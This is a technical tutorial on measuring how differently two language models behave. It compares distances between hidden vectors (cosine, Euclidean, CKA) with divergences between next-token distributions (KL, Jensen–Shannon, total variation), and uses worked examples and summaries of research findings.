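# Measuring how differently two language models behave, beyond the distance between their hidden vectors

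## Language models, hidden vectors and the distances between them

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A developer might compare two models to learn what a round of training changed, and a company might do so to learn whether a cheaper model can replace an expensive one. They can compare the numbers that each model computes internally, or they can give both models the same input and compare the outputs. These two approaches can give different answers about the same pair of models. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They call the first representational similarity and the second functional similarity, and argue that each gives only a partial view.

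### From text to probabilities

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding two updates to the list at every position. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately.

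A hidden vector is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, and its length is the model's width. The smaller model in the Olmo 3 family has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

Only the last of these vectors, the one at the final layer and final position, feeds directly into the prediction. The model rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one column of weights per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

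p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same probabilities, because only the gaps between logits matter.

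To write a text, the program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It can pick at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "yes" has probability 0.67 and a full stop after "yes" has probability 0.9, then "yes." has probability 0.60.

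### Base models and fine-tuned models

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token in large collections of text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) stresses that this training has little to do with answering questions correctly. Textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake, so a base model may well continue an exam question with a wrong answer and the words "The answer is incorrect because". In a demonstration in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a small base model given an instruction continues its text rather than following it.

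Fine-tuning is further training of a model for a particular purpose. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, adjusting its weights to make those responses more probable. In preference tuning, they use pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematics problems.

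Developers can train several models from one base model. From a single Olmo 3 base, Ettinger and colleagues trained a Think version that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, an Instruct version that gives short, direct replies, and an RL-Zero version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. At a given size, these models have the same layers and width as their base, so their hidden vectors can be compared number by number. This makes a base model and its fine-tuned version the easiest pair to compare internally.

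### Distances between hidden vectors

For example, two models might have the hidden vectors u = (2, −1, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2) at the same layer and position.

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two on/off patterns differ. For hidden vectors, the pattern is usually the signs of the numbers. Here the signs are (+, −, +) and (+, +, +), so the Hamming distance is 1.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The difference between u and v is (0, −2, 0), so the distance is 2.

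Cosine similarity measures the angle between the vectors. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. Here the sum is 4 − 1 + 4 = 7 and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 7/9, or about 0.78. The cosine distance is one minus this, about 0.22.

These measures respond to different changes. Doubling v to (4, 2, 4) increases the Euclidean distance from 2 to 4.1 but leaves the Hamming and cosine distances unchanged. Shrinking the middle entries of the original vectors to −0.01 and 0.01 reduces the Euclidean distance to 0.02, while the Hamming distance is still 1. So calling two models' hidden vectors "close" means little unless the reader knows which distance was used, and at which layer and position.

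None of this works directly when the models differ in width. The larger Olmo 3 model has hidden vectors of 5,120 numbers, which can't be subtracted from vectors of 4,096. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead compares the models' vectors on the same inputs. It finds a weighted sum of each model's coordinates such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further such pairs and averages their correlations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks. CKA starts from a table for each model of how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs, and scores how well the two tables agree.

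CCA and CKA both need many inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that, like CCA, is unchanged by invertible linear transformations gives every pair of full-rank representations the same score once the width reaches the number of inputs. Comparing vectors of width 4,096 with such a measure therefore takes more than 4,096 texts. CKA does not have this problem, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its raw score rises with width even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. They correct for this by shuffling which vector belongs to which input, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the similarity above what shuffling produces.

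### Behaviour, and the choices behind any measure of it

A model's behaviour is a function from each possible input to a probability distribution over possible outputs. Two models behave identically if these distributions agree for every input, even if their internal computations differ. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) adopted this view explicitly in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, and allowed that similar models might have completely different internal activations. They described each model by its accuracy on 67 kinds of grammatical test, without using its hidden vectors, and counted two models as similar if the same tests were hard for both. On this measure, two small models of widths 768 and 512 correlated above 0.9 throughout training.

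Nobody can compute the full function. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens. *LLM DNA* (2025) accordingly defines the distance between two models as an average over random samples of prompts, and every practical measure makes some such retreat. Anyone who designs one has to settle four things:

- Which inputs to use. The collection of inputs is the prompt set. It might consist of exam questions, customer messages or random web text, and two models that agree on one may differ on another.
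- Which feature of the output to compare. Candidates include the whole next-token distribution, the top-ranked token, the probability of a complete text, or the meaning of a response.
- How to combine the single comparisons into one number, for example by a mean, a median or a maximum.
- Which differences count as none. A measure of meaning should give zero to two phrasings of the same answer, whereas a measure of style should not.

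The last choice is often implicit in a formula. Choshen and colleagues used correlation, which would rate two models as perfectly similar even if one scored ten points higher than the other on every test. That suited their question about the order in which models learn grammar, but it would be a poor choice for someone deciding which model to buy.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) states its choices unusually clearly, although it compares one model's predictions under different speaker roles, such as user and assistant, rather than two models. It uses 75 held-out texts as inputs and, as the feature, the next-token distribution at each position after deleting control tokens, such as the markers that end a speaker's turn. It compares the distributions at each position by KL divergence, an average log ratio of probabilities, then takes the median over the positions in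 each text and sums these medians over the texts. Deleting the control tokens hides any difference that lies only in how likely the turn is to end. Taking the median gives zero to a text in which 40 of 100 positions change drastically and the other 60 do not change, whereas a mean would register the change.

### Metrics, pseudometrics and divergences

In mathematics, a metric is a distance d that meets four conditions: it is never negative; it is zero only between identical things; the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a; and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly, so d(a, c) is at most d(a, b) + d(b, c). Euclidean distance meets all four, but cosine distance fails the last one. The cosine distance between the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, but going through (1, 1) gives a total of only about 0.29 + 0.29.

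A pseudometric satisfies the conditions of a metric, except that it may be zero between two things that are not identical. Hamming distance on signs is a metric between sign patterns but only a pseudometric between the vectors themselves, since (2, −1, 2) and (5, −3, 1) are different vectors with the same signs.

Behavioural distances can also be zero for models that differ. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) encodes each model's response to each prompt as a vector, averages the Euclidean distances over prompts, and proves that the result is a pseudometric. Different models score zero whenever the encoder gives their responses the same vectors on the prompts tested. The same can happen with any measure on a finite prompt set, because two models can agree on everything in the set and differ elsewhere. A zero therefore means only that the models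 show no difference of the kind measured on those prompts.

A divergence need not meet all the conditions of a metric. It is never negative and is zero only when two probability distributions are equal, but its value may change when the order of the distributions is reversed, and the divergence between two distributions can be larger than the sum of the divergences through a third. KL divergence is the standard example. Total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, is a true metric. Comparing models requires a wider sense of the term, so an output divergence here is any measure of how far apart the models' output distributions are.

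### Fixed text or free generation

Under teacher forcing, both models receive the same fixed text, and we compare their predictions at every position given the same preceding tokens. The name comes from the training practice of having a model predict each token from the true preceding text instead of from its own earlier predictions, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. The method takes little compute because a single pass yields predictions at all positions, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains.

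It also keeps the wording constant, which matters as much for hidden vectors as for outputs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) generated one response per prompt, ran the model over that response under two opposed sets of background instructions, and verified that the response's tokens were identical both times. Any difference between the hidden vectors then had to come from the instructions, not the wording.

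In free generation, each model continues its own text. If two models have an independent 98% chance of choosing the same token at each step, the chance that their texts still match after 100 tokens is 0.98^100, or about 13%. After the first disagreement they are continuing different texts, so a position-by-position comparison no longer shows how they respond to the same text. But users see free generation, and teacher forcing can miss what happens there. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors accumulate when a model continues its own output, and that perplexity, a standard score computed on fixed text, does not capture this. Other researchers had questioned how much the accumulation matters in practice. It is probably safer to compare two models using both methods and report the results separately.

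### The question

Distances between hidden vectors are attractive because they are quick to compute and require no judgement about what counts as a good or a similar answer. But Euclidean and cosine distance don't take into account what the model goes on to compute from the vectors. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) makes this point about distances between input embeddings, and it applies equally to vectors deeper in the model. A hidden vector's effect on the output depends on the layers above it, and fine-tuning can change those layers too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions and concluded that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models turn internal information into answers. This raises the question of when distances between hidden vectors reflect differences in what the models do.

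## Why similar hidden vectors need not mean similar behaviour

Suppose a toy model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and its hidden vector has two coordinates. The last layer sets the logit of A minus the logit of B to 50 times the first coordinate and ignores the second. At h = (0.1, 5) the difference is 5, so A has probability 1/(1 + e^−5), or about 0.993. The table shows what happens when either coordinate changes sign.

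| Hidden vector | Probability of A | Cosine similarity to (0.1, 5) | Euclidean distance | Hamming distance on signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 5) | 0.993 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 5) | 0.007 | 0.9992 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.1, −5) | 0.993 | −0.9992 | 10 | 1 |

Moving from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5) turns a near-certain A into a near-certain B, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors stays close to 1. Moving to (0.1, −5) instead leaves the prediction unchanged, but the cosine similarity falls almost to −1. Euclidean distance is also a poor guide, since the move that leaves the prediction unchanged is 50 times longer than the one that flips it. Hamming distance is 1 for both moves, so it doesn't distinguish them.

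In a real model the mismatch could be worse, because most hidden vectors pass through many more layers before they affect the output.

### Changing the hidden vectors without changing the outputs

Suppose one layer computes the hidden vector h = W₁x from its input x, and the next computes the output W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden vector is now Qh, but the output is

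W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is what it was before. This holds for every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two networks.

In the toy model, we could multiply the first coordinate by 100, divide the second by 100, and have the last layer multiply the first coordinate by 0.5 instead of 50. The vector (0.1, 5) becomes (10, 0.05). The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.025, so the two versions look almost unrelated, although they always give the same probabilities. The change also affects comparisons within the model. The vectors for a confident A and a confident B become (10, 0.05) and (−10, 0.05), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.9992 to about −1, even though the model's behaviour in both cases is unchanged.

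Transformers have nonlinear steps between their layers, so not every Q will work, but rotations and reflections often do. Many current models rescale the hidden vector before each block with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length. *QuaRot* (2024) states the resulting theorem, credited to Ashkboos and colleagues, that one can rotate all the vectors passed between blocks, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same output. Within each block, the input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinear step and the output weights restore it, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The embeddings, every layer and the final matrix that produces the logits must all use the same rotation, according to *ARO* (2026). Models that use LayerNorm instead need some rewriting first, because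 LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and a rotation would interfere with that.

One permitted change is to multiply every hidden vector by −1. The original and altered models produce identical outputs, but their hidden vectors have a cosine similarity of −1 everywhere, and the Hamming distance is near its maximum because every nonzero coordinate changes sign. Engineers also rotate real models in practice, as *QuaRot* does to remove outlying values so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers.

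Rotating a model's hidden vectors doesn't change CKA, because rotation preserves the similarities among inputs within that model, but stretching some coordinates more than others, as in the toy example, can change it. We also can't infer that two models have similar hidden vectors when their behaviour is close but not identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations.

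A base model and its fine-tuned version start with the same coordinates, and fine-tuning seems unlikely to rotate them all at once. A large distance between their hidden vectors is therefore probably not just a change of coordinates. But the two models could still behave differently when the distance is small, because fine-tuning may have changed the later layers or moved the vectors slightly in a direction to which those layers are very sensitive.

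### When the task determines the pattern of similarities

The matrix Q shows that hidden vectors can vary, but not how much they can still vary once training favours some solutions over others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers this for networks with two linear layers, which are simple enough to describe completely. These networks compute W₂W₁x and are trained to minimise the mean squared error. Many pairs of weight matrices reach the minimum, and the paper describes four families of them. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

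| Family | What it minimises besides training error | Does the training data fix the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden vectors plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

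The last column concerns the table of dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of training inputs. Researchers often use this table to study what a network has learned, assuming that inputs with similar hidden vectors play similar roles in the task. For general and least-squares solutions, the table can take almost any form without affecting the network's answers to its training inputs. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic. To illustrate this, they took a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy and chose a solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant when plotted.

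Within each of the two minimum-norm families, the hidden vectors of different solutions can differ only by rotations and reflections. These don't affect dot products, so the training data determine the whole table of dot products, and Braun and colleagues call the representations task-specific. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden vectors under the minimum representation-norm solution. Under the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities also depend on how alike the raw inputs are.

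Whether robustness to noise pushes a network towards a task-specific solution depends on where the noise is. Suppose a network with one hidden number has to multiply its input by 4. It could use weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2, or w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.5. If noise changes the input by e, the output changes by 4e either way. Noise in the input affects the output only through the combined map, where Q cancels out.

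If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight and set the input to 1, an error in w₁ is multiplied by w₂ and an error in w₂ by w₁. The variance of the output is therefore about (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 8σ² for the balanced weights and 64.25σ² for the unbalanced ones. More generally, Braun and colleagues proved that, under a convenient scaling of the noise, the expected loss from parameter noise grows with the size of the hidden vectors plus the size of W₂. The minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so a network that is as robust as possible to parameter noise must have task-specific representations. Robustness to input noise requires only a least-squares solution, and good performance on new data doesn't require task-specific representations either.

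Braun and colleagues simulated networks moving at random among solutions, and tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which families the solutions came from, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function, so it is risky to infer shared function from shared structure. Even when two task-specific networks computed the same function, the similarities among their hidden vectors did not match perfectly if one was a minimum representation-norm solution and the other a minimum weight-norm solution.

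A nonlinear network's hidden vectors can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden vectors for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training set did not change. They could also add redundant hidden units, which changed the similarities between hidden vectors but preserved the network's function exactly. The resulting networks were generally more fragile when noise was added to their parameters.

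The proofs show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour solutions with small norms. If so, similar hidden vectors could indicate similar behaviour more reliably than the theory guarantees, but this has to be checked on trained models.

### Internal similarity and agreement in trained models

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied two-layer transformers trained on a synthetic language of nested brackets, such as "([])[]". To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training strings had 20 types of bracket and were nested at most 10 levels deep. The models had widths from 16 to 256, with three trained at each width from different random starting weights. The paper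 tested the models on bracket patterns absent from the training data and on strings nested up to 20 levels deep.

One study compared models of the same width by the CKA of the vectors that the second attention layer uses to match brackets, and by how often the models predicted the same closing bracket. Wider models had higher CKA, but they agreed less often on unfamiliar strings, and by the end of training the widest models were the least similar in their predictions. Using CKA to rank the models by how similarly they behaved would have put them in the wrong order.

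The rise in CKA is weak evidence by itself, since each width had only three models and Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA tends to rise with width. Similarity between the outputs of the second feed-forward block followed agreement in predictions more closely than similarity between the attention vectors did. Friedman and colleagues had expected the attention vectors to matter most, because they had largely worked out how these models match brackets. They found that the feed-forward outputs were a better guide only by comparing them with the models' predictions.

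Full-size models show a similar mismatch. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared all 91 pairs of 14 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In the middle layers, CKA averaged 0.906 where two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers, and it was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong. Similarity was also higher between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained models (0.612), which suggests that much of a high score can come from the shared transformer design.

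Two models can give different answers even when their CKA is 0.95, but this does not show that internal similarity causes disagreement. CKA depends on the questions used to compute it, and the questions on which two models disagree are different from those on which they agree, and probably harder. In mathematics the relation between difficulty and similarity was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA also varies by layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so a comparison restricted to early layers would miss most of the divergence.

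*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports a more controlled test, in which researchers disabled parts of networks and checked whether similarity scores reflected the effect. Every measure they tried was more sensitive to changes in what a linear classifier could extract from the hidden vectors than to changes in the network's performance. A network may carry information that it doesn't use, and that information still affects similarity scores.

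### A few coordinates can dominate the comparison

Real models have coordinates like the toy model's large, irrelevant second one. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four older language models, each with hidden vectors of 768 numbers. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity between random pairs of tokens. In the final layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed about 97%. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%.

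One coordinate in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate stayed at 180, it would account for about 32,400 of a typical vector's squared length of 32,900. The vectors for two tokens would then have a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 even if their other 767 coordinates were unrelated.

The dominant coordinates also vary a lot across tokens, so they largely determine which tokens look similar, whereas a constant offset alone would leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

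They then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and dominant coordinates often had more effect than ordinary ones, though far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. The test covered only the last four layers, so it doesn't show whether these coordinates matter earlier in the model.

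Newer models differ widely in how large the most extreme values in their hidden vectors are. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. Extreme values can also be confined to particular tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden vector of such a token points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Such a token can ruin a comparison that averages over a whole text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) initially found cosine similarities of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs, because one token near the start dominated the average, and had to leave out the first position.

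Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, cosine similarities matched human judgements of word similarity better in almost every layer. Standardising takes little computation and is worth doing, but it gives every coordinate roughly equal weight, and later layers may not weight them equally.

### Thresholds and sensitive directions

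Even along a single direction, the change in a model's output isn't proportional to the distance its hidden vector moves. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed hidden vectors in the middle of the smallest GPT-2 model by increasing lengths and measured the KL divergence between the original and resulting next-token predictions, averaged over about two million tokens. Short pushes typically had little effect, but beyond a certain length the divergence rose roughly in a straight line. The longest push was 101 units, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real hidden vectors at that layer.

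The effect of a push depended on its direction as well as its length. Pushes along the difference between two realistic hidden vectors changed the output more than pushes in random directions. In an earlier report of plateaus, Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving towards another real vector had an especially strong effect. Lee and Heimersheim corrected this finding by showing that much of the difference arose because such a move partly subtracts the original vector.

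In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave a small Qwen2 model two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a". They then replaced the hidden vector after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' vectors, moving gradually from one to the other. The final-layer vector stayed nearly constant at first, changed sharply in the middle, and then stayed nearly constant again. With prompts of similar meaning, the change was closer to linear.

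Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues mostly measured the effect as a distance between final-layer vectors, which is still a distance between hidden vectors. However, the gap between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve in the examples they checked.

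The feed-forward blocks in these models contain gates, numbers that control how much each unit contributes. Between the two ends of a typical path, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, although the path seemed to cross only one boundary in behaviour. A large Hamming distance, which here counts the sign changes, might therefore correspond to a single change of prediction. The researchers compared only the two ends, so we don't know how many signs changed at the boundary itself.

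Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how the threshold depends on direction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early hidden vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the model passed a set level. Some directions were random, and others represented concepts. To get the gender direction, they took the average vector for sentences such as "He ran home" and subtracted the average for matching sentences such as "She ran home".

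One study tested whether models are especially sensitive to concepts by modelling the response as depending on a sum of terms w|v|^p, where v is the size of the push along a direction and w is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If p is 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions reaches the response threshold at the same push size as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. The study found p of about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concepts. At 2.3, a mixture of two equally sensitive concepts needs a push only about 5% larger than either concept alone.

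When they measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions, so they had to abandon a single threshold for all of them. A Euclidean or cosine distance counts all of these directions equally. Fisher weighting, which counts each direction by its local effect on the output, could correct for this when changes are small, but a plateau suggests that the local effect may not hold for larger changes.

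All these experiments changed a vector inside one model and left the layers above it unchanged. Fine-tuning can change those layers, which can move the thresholds, so a plateau measured in the base model may not hold in the fine-tuned one.

### When representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity

A model computes its output from its hidden vectors, so similar vectors must in some sense lead to similar behaviour. Three recent results make this precise, but each holds only under conditions that ordinary comparisons tend not to meet.

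*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and as functionally similar for a task if the same holds for information about the correct answer. If the answer is a function of the input, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, because representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse is false, because two models could both keep what a task requires and discard different irrelevant details.

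A model need not use the information in its hidden vectors. A second toy model could have the same hidden vectors as the first, but a last layer that multiplies the first coordinate by −50. The two models would then make opposite predictions from identical representations. Almudévar and Ortega state that their guarantee applies to ideal final layers, which extract everything relevant, and not to the models' actual final layers.

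Their framework also has a practical version, which measures what a limited class of predictors can extract. One way to test this is stitching, which trains a simple map from one model's hidden vectors to another's, feeds the result into the second model's upper layers, and checks how much accuracy is lost. They show that this has to be done in both directions, since one model's vectors may contain everything the other needs but not vice versa. Stitching is a better test than raw distance because it uses the second model's actual upper layers. But it only shows that the second model can use the first model's vectors, and the first model may use them differently.

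Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, prove a bound that also covers approximate similarity. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, and an affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They look for the affine map that brings one encoder's vectors as close as possible to the other's, and define the distance d as the largest remaining error over all texts. For any linear classifier built on the target encoder, there is then a classifier on the other encoder whose probabilities differ by at most

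c × ‖A‖ × d,

where c is a constant and ‖A‖ measures how much the classifier's matrix A can stretch a vector. The middle factor explains the toy example. The last layer stretched the first coordinate by 50, so a move of 0.2 could change the difference between the logits by 10.

The bound holds when someone can fit a new classifier to each encoder. To test how useful it is, Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues compared encoders that included 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. On a sentence sentiment task, distances based on aligning the encoders had linear correlations of 0.55 to 0.97 with differences in classifier output, compared with 0.23 for CKA. However, the corresponding rank correlations were only 0.02 to 0.17. A few extreme pairs may have produced most of the linear correlation, in which case the distance would be a poor guide to typical pairs. Rank correlations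 were higher in some of the other tests. They also acknowledge that real encoders may not be related by an affine map.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm for a task. They make many variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task, so the variants keep the same algorithm. If the hidden vectors of one model's variants are no closer to those of the original than to those of the other model, the two models probably share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva also prove necessary and sufficient conditions for two models to share an algorithm, based on representational similarity.

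One study tested a method for detecting whether models use the same algorithm. Its models checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 models for each. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. Yet all 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers were nearly always the same. The method therefore detected differences in algorithm, not differences in behaviour on these inputs. It also requires knowing which parts of a model matter for the task, and a single distance between two models cannot replace its comparison over many variants.

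A typical comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version covers one pair of models and a limited set of texts, and finds a small but nonzero distance between their hidden vectors. It therefore can't establish that the vectors contain exactly the same information, or bound the error on other texts. More importantly, each model keeps its own upper layers, which can produce different outputs from similar vectors. The affine result is useful to a developer who plans to train a new classifier on either model's hidden vectors, because the classifier will replace those layers. A company deciding whether one chatbot can replace another will use the models as they are, so it needs to compare their outputs.

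## Comparing next-token distributions

The most direct way to compare two models' outputs is to give both the same text and look at the probabilities they assign to the next token. Researchers mostly use four measures of the difference between these probabilities, and the choice of measure can change which of two pairs of models counts as further apart.

### Four measures at one position

Let p(i) be the probability that the first model gives to token i, and q(i) the probability that the second model gives to it.

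KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln[p(i)/q(i)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL answers the question of how much worse the second model is than the first at predicting what the first model writes.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with their average, m(i) = [p(i) + q(i)]/2:

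JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the models, samples a token from it and shows you only the token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information the token gives about which model produced it. It can't exceed the information in the coin toss, which is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Total variation is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|.

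The total variation distance (TV) between two next-token distributions equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. If a fair coin decides which model produces a token, the best possible guesser who sees only that token names the right model with probability (1 + TV)/2.

A flip occurs when the two models rank different tokens first. It tells us whether greedy decoding would continue the text differently.

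The table gives all four for a vocabulary of two tokens, with the divergences in nats.

| p | q | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 | 0.3 | No |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.999999, 0.000001) | 1.056 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.1 | No |

In the first row, KL is 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0204 − 0.0196 = 0.0008. The two distributions are almost identical, and someone guessing which model produced a single sampled token would be right only 51% of the time, but greedy decoding picks a different token from each model.

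In the second row, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226, nearly 300 times as large as in the first row, even though both models rank the same token first. A company that samples its responses would see a larger difference in the second pair, but one that uses greedy decoding would see a difference only in the first.

Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the first model's margin, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The probability lost by the old top token and the probability gained by the new one must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the second row, the margin is 0.8, so a flip would need a total variation of at least 0.4, but it is only 0.3.

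### Why KL is asymmetric and unbounded

KL changes when we swap the models because it weights each log ratio by the first model's probabilities. In the third row of the table, the first model gives a token a probability of 0.1, and the second gives it a probability of one in a million. The log ratio for this token is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. KL(p‖q) weights it by 0.1, whereas KL(q‖p) weights it by one in a million. So anyone reporting a KL should state its direction.

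If the second model's probability for that token fell further, to 10^−12, KL(p‖q) would rise to 2.44 nats, and it would grow without limit as the probability approached zero. Total variation would never exceed 0.1, because only a tenth of the probability can move. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small total variation, but the converse is false.

This sensitivity is useful when rare outputs matter. Suppose a token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The total variation is about 0.001, the same as if a token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.499. KL is about 0.006 nats in the first case and 0.000002 nats in the second.

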